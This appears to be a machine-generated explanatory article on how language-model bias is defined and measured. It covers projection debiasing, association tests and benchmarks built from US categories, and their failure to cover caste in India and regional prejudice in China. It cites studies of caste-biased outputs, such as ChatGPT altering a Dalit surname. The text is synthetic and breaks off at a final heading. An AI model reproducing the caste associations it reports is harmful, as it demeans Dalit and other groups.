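# Whether definitions of bias in language models carry over between cultures, regions and periods

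## What are bias subspaces and bias classifiers?

Social bias in a language model is a systematic difference in how the model represents, describes or serves people according to a social category such as gender, religion or caste. Researchers call such a category a sensitive attribute, meaning that a system should not treat people unjustly on the basis of it. Language models learn by predicting words in very large collections of text, and they pick up the associations in that text as well as its grammar and facts. If the text mentions nurses mostly alongside women, the model will tend to associate nurses with women.

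To measure or reduce that tendency, somebody has to define it in a form that a computer can apply. Researchers often use two kinds of tool for this. A bias subspace is a direction, or a small set of directions, that researchers take to encode a sensitive attribute in the numbers a model uses to represent words. A bias classifier is a separate model trained on labelled examples to flag text as stereotyped, toxic or hateful. With both tools, people decide beforehand what counts as bias, and for most published tools they did so in English and from an American point of view. Using such a tool on another language, country or period is called transfer. A transferred tool may perform badly because of the transfer, or because it never worked well in the first place. Telling which is the cause takes some knowledge of how the tools work.

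### Words as lists of numbers

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model uses to represent a word or a longer piece of text. Training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts across a large body of text (a corpus). One widely used set of English embeddings, produced by running a program called word2vec on Google News articles, has 300 numbers for each of three million words and phrases.

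The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

u·v is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Differences between vectors carry meaning too. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "queen" from "king", so a program can solve analogy puzzles by arithmetic. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same arithmetic on the Google News embedding produces the sexist analogy in its title. The paper also proposed a remedy, Hard Debias, which many later methods build on.

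### Finding a gender direction and deleting it

Hard Debias starts from ten pairs of hand-picked words, known as seed words, that differ mainly in gender: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. For each pair, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted one word's vector from the other's. The ten differences do not all point the same way, because the words in a pair differ in more than gender. For example, "man" has other uses, as in "man the station" and "oh man!". They therefore used principal component analysis, a standard procedure that finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. A single direction, written b when scaled to length one, accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences.

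For any word vector v, the number v·b tells how far the word leans toward one gender or the other. Deleting the lean means subtracting that much of b:

v' = v − (v·b)b

This operation is a projection. When the bias subspace has several directions at right angles to one another, the method subtracts one such term for each direction.

An invented example with three numbers per word shows the arithmetic. Let he = (1, 0, 0), she = (−1, 0, 0) and cleaner = (−0.4, 0.9, 0.5). The difference between "he" and "she" is (2, 0, 0), so b = (1, 0, 0). The product cleaner·b is −0.4, which puts "cleaner" on the female side. Subtracting −0.4 times b from "cleaner" leaves (0, 0.9, 0.5). Before the subtraction, "cleaner" had a cosine of 0.36 with "she" and −0.36 with "he". Afterwards both cosines are 0, and the other two numbers, which represent the rest of the word's meaning, are unchanged.

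The method should not change words such as "mother" and "queen", because their definitions include gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used dictionary definitions to list 218 gender-specific words, then trained a linear classifier on that list to find others, which brought the total to 6,449 of the three million words. They treated the rest as neutral. They describe this choice of words as subjective and advise adapting it to the application. An optional step, equalizing, places the two words in pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" at the same distance from every neutral word, so that "babysit" is no longer closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather".

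To check the result, the team generated the 150 strongest he–she analogies and asked ten crowd workers to rate each one. A majority judged 19% of them stereotyped before the treatment and 6% after it. The treatment changed the answer to "He is to doctor as she is to" from "nurse" to "physician", and scores on standard tests of word similarity hardly changed. The team used only raters living in the United States for consistency, noting that gender associations vary by culture and person. The drop from 19% to 6% therefore reflects American raters' judgments about English words and doesn't show that gender bias was removed.

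### The association test

Another way of measuring bias does without raters. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair up words. Their version, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), takes four word lists. Two hold the targets, for instance male names X and female names Y. Two hold the attributes, for instance career words A and family words B. Each target word w gets a score:

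s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

The effect size then compares the two target lists:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / (standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together)

Zero means no difference, and the largest possible value is 2. A permutation test gives the significance level by randomly splitting the target words into two lists of equal size and counting how often the random lists have a bigger gap than the real ones.

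Caliskan and colleagues ran a WEAT with eight male and eight female first names on an embedding of 840 billion words of web text and found an effect of 1.81. The corresponding experiment with 38,797 human participants had found an effect of 0.72. They warn against comparing the two figures directly, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words, not people. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also advises caution with WEAT results, citing a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

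In the invented example, suppose A contains only "she" and B contains only "he". The score of "cleaner" is then 0.36 − (−0.36), or about 0.72, before the projection and 0 after it. Projection removes an association measured against the seed words, but a test that uses other words, such as first names, may still find one.

### From words to sentences

The word2vec embedding gives each word one fixed vector. Later models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, compute a word's vector from the whole sentence, so there is no fixed list of word vectors to correct. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) extended Hard Debias to these models in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* and called their method SENT-DEBIAS.

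Their procedure again begins with seed words. They used the same ten pairs as Bolukbasi and colleagues for gender, and six triples for religion. The triples cover the faiths (Judaism, Christianity, Islam), their followers (Jews, Christians, Muslims), the adjectives (Jewish, Christian, Muslim), holy books (Torah, Bible, Quran), places of worship (synagogue, church, mosque) and religious offices (rabbi, priest, imam). Next they found real sentences containing one of these words and swapped in its counterparts, so that a sentence about Jewish history also yielded one about Christian history and one about Muslim history. The sentences came from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, the television series *Friends* and spoken video reviews. They then ran all the sentences through the model, applied principal component analysis to the resulting vectors and kept the first few directions as the bias subspace.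 For every new sentence, the method subtracts the vector's projection onto that subspace, the same operation that produces v' for a word.

Liang and colleagues assume that one subspace per attribute works for all sentences, whatever their topic or tone. They also assume that the words in a triple mean the same thing apart from religion, which is doubtful for rabbi, priest and imam, whose roles differ. Because nobody can list all the sentences in which gender is irrelevant, the method subtracts the gender component from every sentence, including ones like "she gave birth to me", where gender is part of the meaning.

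The results, all in English, were mixed. On six gender tests adapted from WEAT, the average effect size in BERT fell from 0.354 to 0.256, whereas correcting the words one at a time and averaging them raised it to 0.861. But on one of the six tests, which pairs gendered terms with career and family words, the effect went from 0.108 to −0.437, which is larger and in the opposite direction. On a religion score where 1 means no bias, BERT rose from 0.035 to 0.379.

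### Classifiers that learn from labels

A bias classifier starts from example texts instead of word pairs. Someone collects the texts, perhaps comments from a website, and writes guidelines for what counts as hateful or stereotyped. Annotators then label each text. When they disagree, the project commonly keeps the majority's label and drops the minority's from the data.

Training then fits a model to the labels. The simplest model turns each text into an embedding h and computes a weighted sum, u·h + c, where u is a list of weights and c is a constant. Training adjusts u and c until texts that the annotators labelled hateful tend to score high and the rest low. A standard function can convert the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Larger classifiers replace the weighted sum with a neural network, but they are also trained to match the labels.

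The last step is to set the threshold. A comment that scores 0.6 counts as hateful if the operator sets the threshold at 0.5 and as harmless at 0.7. Lowering the threshold catches more hateful comments but wrongly flags more innocent ones. The operator cannot learn from the data whether it is worse to miss a hateful comment or to flag an innocent one, because that depends on what they want to avoid.

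Researchers also use classifiers to measure bias in other models. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021) had a model continue two sentence openings that differed only in a gendered word. A ready-made classifier then scored both continuations for sentiment and for "regard", the social esteem that a text expresses toward a group. They used the gap between the scores to measure bias over whole sentences, so the measure missed anything the classifier failed to detect. They criticise fixed word lists as too narrow for models that must handle many contexts, and their method finds bias-sensitive words automatically. However, it does so by projecting the vocabulary onto a bias subspace, and they refer to the 2016 word pairs for swapping one gender for the other.

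Some methods combine bias subspaces and bias classifiers through a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on embeddings to test whether an attribute is present in them. Iterative nullspace projection, for example, trains a probe, removes from the embeddings the direction the probe relies on, and repeats.

### What people decide in advance

All these methods depend on decisions that somebody made before the first calculation.

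| Decision | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attributes | Which kinds of bias the tool can register at all | Gender alone for Hard Debias; gender and religion for SENT-DEBIAS |
| Groups within each attribute | Who can appear as a target of bias | Two genders; Jews, Christians and Muslims |
| Seed words | Which contrast defines the attribute | Mary and John as a gender pair |
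| Corpus | Whose usage the numbers reflect | Google News; dialogue from *Friends* |
| Annotators and raters | Whose judgement counts as correct | The US crowd workers of Bolukbasi and colleagues |
| Date | Which period's usage and norms the tool preserves | Names from the 1990 US census in a test by Caliskan and colleagues |

An omission at the first step is hard to notice later. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) points out that an expert in the United States may never think to test for caste. The date of the data can matter even within one country. Caliskan and colleagues compared the gender lean of occupation words with American labour statistics for 2015 and found a correlation of 0.90. For first names, they had only the 1990 census and found a correlation of 0.84. They suggest the age of the census data as a possible reason for the lower correlation.

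### What projection leaves behind

Even for English gender bias, where the seed words and the test words come from the same culture, projection removes less bias than its scores suggest. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argue that it mostly hides the bias. For example, let a second invented word be nanny = (−0.5, 0.8, 0.6). Its cosine with "cleaner" is 0.988 before projection and 0.991 after. Neither word leans toward "she" after the projection, but they are as close to each other as before, so a program will still apply what it learns about nannies to cleaners.

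Gonen and Goldberg tested this on the Hard Debias embedding itself. They took the 500 most female-leaning and the 500 most male-leaning words, judged by the original vectors, and had an algorithm sort the treated vectors into two clusters without giving it any gender labels. The clusters matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words, against 99.9% for the untreated vectors. They then trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 strongly leaning words and used it to predict the lean of 4,000 others. It was right 88.88% of the time, against 98.25% for the untreated vectors. Association tests with first names in place of "he" and "she" still found significant links between women and family and between men and careers. A different method, which confines gender to one number of each vector during training, left even more gender information in the rest of the vector, and the classifier was right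 96.53% of the time.

Some of this remaining similarity is harmless. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noted that "mathematician" and "geometry" are both associated with men, but are similar for reasons unrelated to gender. Breaking up every such cluster would destroy ordinary meaning, and the clustering test cannot separate the harmless similarities from the harmful ones. I think the objection still applies to any hiring program, because the program can use the remaining similarities whatever their origin. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a résumé classifier that is not given an applicant's gender but still learns to favour men from words associated with gender.

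One response is to delete more directions, which requires knowing how many there are. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) repeated the principal component analysis on three English word embeddings. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variation among gender pairs, and the first ten for over 93%. These percentages partly reflect the length of the list, because the analysis cannot return more components than there are word pairs. The effects of deletion are more informative. Removing the first component brought the direct lean of neutral words close to zero in all three embeddings. As further components were removed, WEAT scores fell slowly and sometimes rose again, while each removal shifted the vectors further and changed more of the words' nearest neighbours.

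Models that process whole sentences or images show a similar spread. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch BERT from scratch and found gender distributed over several dimensions. They also cite earlier work that put the number of directions in the hundreds. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, measured the spread in a model that embeds pictures and captions together. A probe correctly identified the gender of a face from its embedding 94.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing one direction lowered the probe's accuracy to 92.9%, removing five lowered it to 67.7%, and removing ten lowered it to 59.3%.

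Removing more directions also affects other attributes. When Zhao and colleagues removed ten directions for race, the accuracy of the gender probe dropped from 94.7% to 68.3%. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a comparable overlap in language models, where neurons tied to gender, nationality or class also carry a significant part of the other biases among the seven kinds it examines. A subspace labelled "gender" may therefore also contain a good deal of information about other attributes.

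Researchers use "erasure" to mean removing an attribute so thoroughly that a simple classifier can no longer detect it. Linear methods can hide an attribute from linear probes, but *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that non-linear predictors can still recover it, and calls the non-linear version of the problem largely open. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests its method on data including biographies from 28 professions, with gender as the attribute to erase.

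A probe that finds no bias is only weak evidence that a model is unbiased. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, show that the result depends heavily on what share of the test sentences mention a group. They measure performance by the AUC, the probability that a random text from one group scores higher than a random text from the other, where 0.5 is chance. When every sentence contains a marker such as "he" or "she", the AUC is close to 1. When only a fraction α of the sentences does, their formula gives a maximum AUC, which is 1 − (1 − α)²/2 for perfectly separable groups. With markers in three sentences out of ten, that maximum is about 0.76, however biased the model is. Small samples add uncertainty, and halving it takes four times as many sentences. An auditor with a few hundred sentences in a new language, few of which name a group, could easily conclude that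 a model is unbiased when there is too little data to tell.

Even in English, debiasing works less well for race and religion than for gender. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared five methods on the same models. On sentence versions of WEAT, SENT-DEBIAS lowered BERT's average gender effect from 0.620 to 0.434, but the race effect only from 0.620 to 0.612 and the religion effect from 0.492 to 0.439. Iterative nullspace projection lowered the gender effect further, to 0.204, but raised the race effect to 0.639. On GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, SENT-DEBIAS increased the religion effect from 0.376 to 0.547. The gender version of SENT-DEBIAS also more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 30.2 to 65.5.

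That damage makes even good scores hard to interpret. Some benchmarks count how often a model gives a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its opposite. The ideal score is 50%, which a model that picks at random would also get. Meade and colleagues add that North American crowd workers wrote the examples in two of their three benchmarks, and that all three can be used to detect bias but not to prove its absence. Self-Debias, the most consistent of the five methods, uses no subspace. It prompts the model to produce discriminatory text and then lowers the probability of the words that this prompt makes likely.

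These English figures are the baseline for any claim about transfer. A method that shifts racial bias in BERT by 0.008 on American tests has almost no effect there, so its failure in another country reveals little about that country. A tool's failure elsewhere is informative only if the tool works on the data it was made for.

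## Which groups do fixed lists of sensitive attributes leave out?

Many lists of sensitive attributes derive from American employment law, through two benchmarks from New York University. Neither benchmark has a category for prejudice based on caste or on region of origin within a country. Those prejudices matter a great deal in India and China, the two most populous countries.

### From employment law to benchmark

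*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania et al., 2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they describe. One pair calls people in trailer parks alcoholics, then says the same of people in mansions. Crowd workers in the United States wrote the sentences. A model free of "American cultural stereotypes" should prefer the more stereotyped sentence in half the pairs. The pairs cover nine categories: race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, age, nationality, disability, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. The paper describes these as a narrowed version of the list kept by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work.

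CrowS-Pairs has no category for genetic information or pregnancy, though US federal employment law covers both, pregnancy as a form of sex discrimination. It does include physical appearance and socioeconomic status, which that law does not list, so "narrowed" is only partly accurate.

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the same nine categories to test question answering. Its 325 templates expand into 58,492 questions. In a typical one, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class, and the model has to say who is bad at maths. Unless the text contains the answer, the right choice is "unknown". Parrish and colleagues took most of their categories from the EEOC, but deliberately went beyond it by including weight under physical appearance. They warn that a low score is not evidence that a model would look unbiased in another culture. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*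 (2022), a general test suite, adopted BBQ, which made a list written for American English part of routine testing.

Laws elsewhere define the list differently. The British Equality Act of 2010 has a closed list of nine protected characteristics. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has an open one, banning discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, language, property, birth and a dozen others. Article 15 of the Indian constitution has a short list that explicitly includes caste.

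| Attribute | US federal employment law | CrowS-Pairs and BBQ | UK Equality Act | EU Charter, Article 21 | Indian constitution, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes, from 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pregnancy | Yes | No | Yes | Not named | No |
| Physical appearance | No | Yes | No | Not named | No |
| Socioeconomic status | No | Yes | No | As "property" and "social origin" | No |
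| Caste | No | No | Not named | Not named, but "birth" and "social origin" come close | Yes |
| Place of birth within the country | No | No | No | Not named | Yes |

A developer who copied the Indian article instead of the American list would gain caste and place of birth but lose age and disability. No country's list is complete, but a legal list, unlike a benchmark, has courts to interpret it. In 2014 a British appeal tribunal held that caste can in some cases count as part of a person's ethnic origins, which the Equality Act covers under race. Interpretation can't extend a set of seed words in this way. If the words for race are "black" and "white", the resulting subspace encodes whatever separates those words, however a judge interprets "race".

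### What projection does to an unlisted attribute

For the projection method, the effect of an omission can be worked out exactly. Let b be the gender direction that the method deletes, and let c be the direction that encodes caste, both of length one. After the projection, the caste lean of a word v is

v'·c = v·c − (v·b)(b·c)

If the two directions are at right angles, b·c is zero, the last term vanishes and the caste lean stays as it was.

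In the invented example, "cleaner" started as (−0.4, 0.9, 0.5), and deleting its gender component left (0, 0.9, 0.5). Suppose the third number represents caste, with positive values indicating an association with Dalits, so the caste direction is c = (0, 0, 1). Dalits are at the bottom of the Indian caste order, and others once called them untouchable and confined them to work such as cleaning sewers. The caste component of "cleaner" stays at 0.5 after the projection. Its cosine with c rises slightly, from 0.45 to 0.49, because the projection shortens the vector.

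When the caste direction c overlaps with the gender direction, deleting gender can either lower or raise a word's caste lean. Suppose c = (−0.6, 0, 0.8), which tilts toward the female side, as it might if the corpus mentioned Dalit women more often than Dalit men. Deleting gender then lowers the caste lean of "cleaner" from 0.64 to 0.40. If c is instead (0.6, 0, 0.8), which tilts toward the male side, deleting gender raises the lean from 0.16 to 0.40.

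With either tilt, the projection deletes only the part of c that lies along b. The rest has length √(1 − (b·c)²), which is 0.8 here. Two names that differed only in caste are still 80% as far apart as before, and a probe could easily separate them. The caste direction disappears only if it lies entirely inside the deleted subspace.

Overlap of this kind occurs in real models. In one picture-and-caption model, deleting race directions also made gender harder to detect. So removing a listed attribute may accidentally weaken an unlisted one, or strengthen its association with particular words. A developer who leaves caste out of the subspace usually leaves it out of the tests too, and so will not find out which happened.

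### What researchers outside English have measured

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, reviewed 106 papers on bias in multilingual and non-English models, published up to the end of 2024. The papers used 124 benchmarks in 67 languages and covered 24 social dimensions, but very unevenly. Gender bias appears in 92 of the papers, and 72 papers represent gender only as male and female. Almost two thirds of the single-language tests are in Indo-European languages, and there are none in Hausa or Javanese, which are among the world's 35 most widely spoken languages.

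English-language research has a similar slant. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers on AI bias published at major conferences over ten years. Gender appears in 79.9% of them, race or ethnicity in 30.2%, age in 20.6%, religion in 19.1% and nationality in 13.2%. They also found that 155 of the papers give no definition of bias beyond a technical one. Researchers who have not said what makes an association unjust have no particular reason to look beyond the categories in earlier benchmarks.

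Many non-English benchmarks take their categories from existing tests. Of the 106 papers that Gamboa and colleagues reviewed, 35 adapted an existing test, 45 wrote their own and 26 did some of each. Developers documented how they dealt with cultural differences for only 45 of the 124 benchmarks. For another 65, local annotators or experts took part but left no record of what they changed, so later users can't check whether the work was good. For the remaining 14, there is no sign that anyone considered cultural differences.

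Developers who adapted the list added some attributes and merged others. Indian researchers added caste. A Chinese team added disease and household registration, the official status that ties a person's access to schools and other services to a particular place. A Korean team added pregnancy, marital status and family structure. Developers in Sweden and South Korea regarded racism as mainly a concern of English-speaking countries and merged race with ethnicity and nationality.

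Some of these additions fill gaps that have little to do with culture. Pregnancy is on the American legal list and marriage is on the British one, but CrowS-Pairs and BBQ include neither because they cover only a selection of attributes. Caste is a clearer case of a list not carrying over between cultures, since an American legal list would not have supplied it.

Merging categories can also leave groups out. A single score for race, ethnicity and nationality can look acceptable because the model does well on nationality, even if it does badly on a small ethnic minority. In a subspace method, the first direction captures the contrast that varies most among the seed words, so removing that direction may leave the weaker contrasts largely in place.

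### Caste: a test with indirect cues

The traditional caste order has four ranks: Brahmins (priests and teachers), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (labourers), with Dalits outside and below them. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models treat caste and five other attributes. It starts from BBQ and an Indian version of it, and replaces the group labels with indirect cues. A Brahmin, for example, becomes "Person A", who wears a janeu, the sacred thread of upper-caste Hindu men. The model then has to answer a question that the text gives no basis for answering.

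The bias score follows BBQ's formula:

score = (1 − share of "unknown" answers) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers among the rest − 1)

The bias score runs from −1 to 1. A model scores 0 if it always answers "unknown" or guesses evenly between the two people. Eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download) averaged 0.05 when the text named the groups openly and 0.31 when it used indirect cues. When the cue was an irrelevant detail, such as a blue pen, the models answered correctly at least 93% of the time, so the format of the questions does not explain the rise.

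Caste had the worst average score, at 0.60. The first factor in the formula cannot exceed 1, so a score of 0.60 means that at least 80% of the definite answers followed the stereotype. Socioeconomic status averaged 0.43, age 0.30, region 0.15 and religion 0.11. Vedula and colleagues describe gender as the least affected, but three of the eight models scored above 0.3 on it, which would put its average above religion's unless some of the other five scored below zero.

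Several models that generally avoided stereotypes about openly named groups did not avoid them for caste. When the text named caste openly, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.48 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 0.41. The corresponding average for socioeconomic status was 0.03. These results are consistent with developers having trained the models against a list that omitted caste, although the experiment did not examine the training.

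Vedula and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by giving the models fairness instructions and five worked examples. The average over all six attributes fell from 0.31 to 0.06. Gender and region dropped to 0.01, religion to 0.02 and socioeconomic status to 0.04, while caste stayed at 0.23. Someone testing only the American categories would have concluded that the bias was almost gone. Including socioeconomic status in the list would not have revealed the remaining caste bias indirectly, because the bias measured for socioeconomic status had also nearly disappeared.

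One weakness in the comparison between attributes is that the caste figure rests on at most 16 phrases. Ten annotators in India checked 16 candidate cues for caste, while 100 annotators checked 124 cues for all the other attributes. Some cues may also signal their group more strongly than others, which would raise the score for that attribute. The method also leaves out some groups. Vedula and colleagues dropped race because annotators did not agree on any of its cues, and non-binary people because none of the cues for them were kept.

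### Caste in commercial models

Commercial models did better on the same test, though not uniformly. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 on caste and 0.10 overall, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite scored 0.15 and 0.03. Both are small, cheap models, and Vedula and colleagues tested them on only 600 items across all attributes and conditions.

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) describes a test in which researchers had ChatGPT-5 complete the sentence "The sewage cleaner is". It often answered "Dalit", the same association as in the invented example. It overwhelmingly answered "Brahmin" when asked who is clever. Over thousands of prompts, people with upper-caste surnames such as Sharma and Iyer appeared as engineers and professors, while names that signal a Dalit background appeared near mentions of dirt and danger.

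Prompts of this kind push a model toward naming some group, so they show which association is strongest, not how often it would appear in ordinary use. The journalist Nilesh Christopher describes a case from ordinary use in *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias* (2025). The sociologist Dhiraj Singha had ChatGPT polish the English of a fellowship application. It also changed his surname, which signals a Dalit background, to Sharma, a high-caste name, apparently based on the "s" in his email address. Sharma is also a very common name, so the change may reflect its frequency as much as its caste rank, but the effect on the applicant is the same.

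In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran a much more controlled experiment on matchmaking. They took 200 anonymised profiles from Shaadi.com, a large Indian marriage site, and made 25 versions of each by combining five castes with five income levels. They then had five models rate the profiles from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability. The models were GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4, a small version of Qwen2, and BharatGPT, which was developed for Indian languages.

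The models rated matches within a caste up to about 30% higher than matches between castes. Ratings fell as the distance between the two castes grew, and Dalit candidates received a further penalty. When GPT-5-nano rated women on behalf of a Dalit man, it gave Shudra candidates 5.65 and Brahmin candidates 4.63. Gemini distinguished most sharply between castes and Qwen2 least. BharatGPT, a model built for India, also rated Dalits lower. Every caste appeared at every income level, so income differences cannot explain the pattern.

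How far this counts as bias is debatable. The prompt told the model to judge from the point of view of someone who "comes from a traditional family", and one of the three questions was whether relatives and friends would accept the match. Naik and colleagues cite a 2012 survey that put marriages between castes at about 5% of all marriages in India, so a model that predicted equal acceptance would be inaccurate. They treat the ratings as judgments from an assigned perspective, not as the models' own preferences. The experiment shows that the models can apply the caste hierarchy in detail when asked. If a matchmaking service used such ratings to rank candidates, its compatibility scores would reproduce that hierarchy, even if the ratings didn't reflect the models' own preferences.

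Adding caste to the list also leaves open which groups to count. Naik and colleagues used the four ranks and Dalits, but left out the Adivasi (India's indigenous communities) and the many sub-castes within each rank. *AMBEDKAR* (Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues, 2025) used finer categories, having models fill in a missing word in sentences about particular communities. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, favoured dominant groups such as Brahmins and Banias and under-represented the Valmiki and Chamar, two Dalit communities. A test that treats all Dalits as one group could not detect a difference between those two communities.

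The broadest recent list for India is in *Safety Alignment Illusion* (Bhatnagar, August 2026), which uses six axes: caste, religion, region, socioeconomic status, spoken language, and combinations of several attributes. A panel of 20 teachers, academics and native speakers reviewed the stereotypes for 27 groups. Bhatnagar ran the resulting 2,604 prompts, in six languages, on six open models and four commercial embedding models.

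For the open models, the score measures how strongly a model favours the stereotyped completion over its opposite, and it is zero if the model favours the opposite. Average scores ranged from 1.30 for Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, to 1.46 for Bengali, with English at 1.40. Bhatnagar classes all of these as moderate bias.

The "moderate" label means little, because the scoring rule counts inconsistency as bias. A model that leans 2 points toward the stereotype on half the prompts and 2 points against it on the other half has no overall preference, yet it would score 1.0, which is also "moderate" on this scale. The paper states that English showed the least bias in the open models, although three of the Indian languages have lower averages. The main results compare prompt languages, not axes, so they do not show whether caste fares worse than religion or region. The open models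 include GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The study's list of axes is more useful than its scores for identifying omitted groups, because it includes region and spoken language, which are not categories in CrowS-Pairs or BBQ.

### Regional prejudice in China

In China, a person's home province can attract the kind of stereotype that American benchmarks test for under race or nationality. A well-known example is the claim that people from Henan, a populous province in central China, are petty thieves. Lan, Su and colleagues (2025), in *McBE*, cite it as one reason for building a Chinese benchmark, which has 4,077 items in 12 categories. Some categories, such as gender, health and socioeconomic status, follow Chinese labour and disability law. Others, such as sexual minorities and subcultures, go beyond the law, and region has its own category. The 30 annotators came from provinces across China,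 and each had lived outside their birth province for at least five years.

ImplicitBBQ and McBE use the label "region" for different kinds of groups. In ImplicitBBQ it covers people from different countries, and celebrating the Fourth of July is a cue that someone is American. In McBE it covers groups within China. A good score on one is therefore no evidence of a good score on the other.

On McBE, where higher scores mean less bias, the models did comparatively well on region and religion and worst on nationality and race. Models therefore don't always handle an attribute badly when the American lists leave it out. One possible explanation, which Lan and colleagues did not test, is that many of the models came from Chinese companies, whose developers would know about prejudice against people from Henan even without a benchmark.

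The scores are also hard to interpret because they average five different tasks. Two tasks measure whether the model prefers one group over another when only the group in a sentence changes. The other three measure whether it can classify, explain and rate a biased sentence as the Chinese annotators did. Results on the two kinds of task can move in opposite directions as models get larger. Larger models generally did better on the three recognition tasks, but on one of the preference tasks the smallest Qwen2.5 model scored 87.69 and the largest 77.11. Lan and colleagues attribute the small model's better score to near-random choices. A model could therefore have a high average for region because it recognises an insult to people from Henan, and still prefer a job applicant from somewhere else.

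## Do the same bias tests measure the same thing in different regions and languages?

A gender bias test may not measure the same thing everywhere, even though gender is on almost every list of sensitive attributes. Any bias test consists of particular words or sentences, and these can carry a stereotype in one place and not in another. Before psychologists compare two groups' scores, they require measurement invariance, which means that the test has to measure the same thing in both groups. A bias test can fail this requirement because the cultures differ, because the translation is bad, or because its scores were never stable.

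### English text from six regions

Borah, Garimella and Mihalcea (2025), in *Towards Region-aware Bias Evaluation Metrics*, kept the language fixed and varied only the place. They used a collection of English web pages with each page's country inferred from its address (.in for India, for example). For each of six regions, they drew 94,000 examples from each of the three countries with the most English text, or 282,000 per region. They trained a separate word2vec embedding on each region's text and ran the same association tests (WEAT) on all six.

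In the table, a positive score means that the text links men with careers, maths or science. The last column is a control unrelated to gender, where a positive score means that flowers lie closer to pleasant words than insects do. The bottom row gives Caliskan and colleagues' scores from their much larger web corpus.

| Region | Career–family | Maths–arts | Science–arts | Flowers–insects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
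| Africa | 1.798 | 1.429 | 1.247 | 0.312 |
| Asia | 1.508 | 1.187 | 0.330 | 0.869 |
| Europe | 1.610 | 0.334 | −0.655 | 0.332 |
| North America | 1.885 | 0.703 | 0.036 | 0.382 |
| Oceania | 1.727 | 1.158 | 0.725 | 0.660 |
| South America | −0.574 | 0.532 | 0.912 | 0.412 |
| Original web corpus | 1.81 | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.5 |

Taken at face value, the results show that English text from South America associates women with careers and men with family, and that European text associates women with science. Borah and colleagues see these differences as preliminary support for their view that gender bias takes different forms in different regions.

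The two negative scores are weak evidence of a reversed stereotype. With eight words on each side, as in the original test, random splits of the words would produce a gap as wide as South America's about a quarter of the time and one as wide as Europe's about a fifth of the time. The published p-values don't settle whether the stereotype is reversed, because the p-value for North America's science score of 0.036 is 0.00001, although random splits should produce a larger gap about half the time.

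South America's career–family score differs from North America's, which is close to the maximum of 2. But the original test uses American first names such as John and Lisa, and Chilean websites in English may mention few people with those names.

The control column is a bigger problem. The flowers–insects test gave 1.5 on the original corpus but only 0.382 on the North American text. North Americans presumably still prefer flowers to insects, so the more likely explanation is that 282,000 examples are too few for a stable embedding. The science–arts test also supports this explanation, since it gave 1.24 on the original corpus, which Caliskan and colleagues thought might be disproportionately American, but 0.036 on the North American sample. That difference is more than half the range between regions.

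The samples also represent their regions only roughly. A third of the North American sample comes from Bermuda, and the African sample comes from Nigeria, Mali and Gabon. The collection has 84 million English examples for Chile but only 8.5 million for the United States, presumably because most American sites use addresses such as .com that aren't tied to a country. The most frequent phrases in an African topic labelled "fashion and lifestyle" include "nike air", "tods outlet" and "pas cher" (French for "cheap"), which look more like advertising spam than African views on fashion.

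### Finding stereotypes in the text itself

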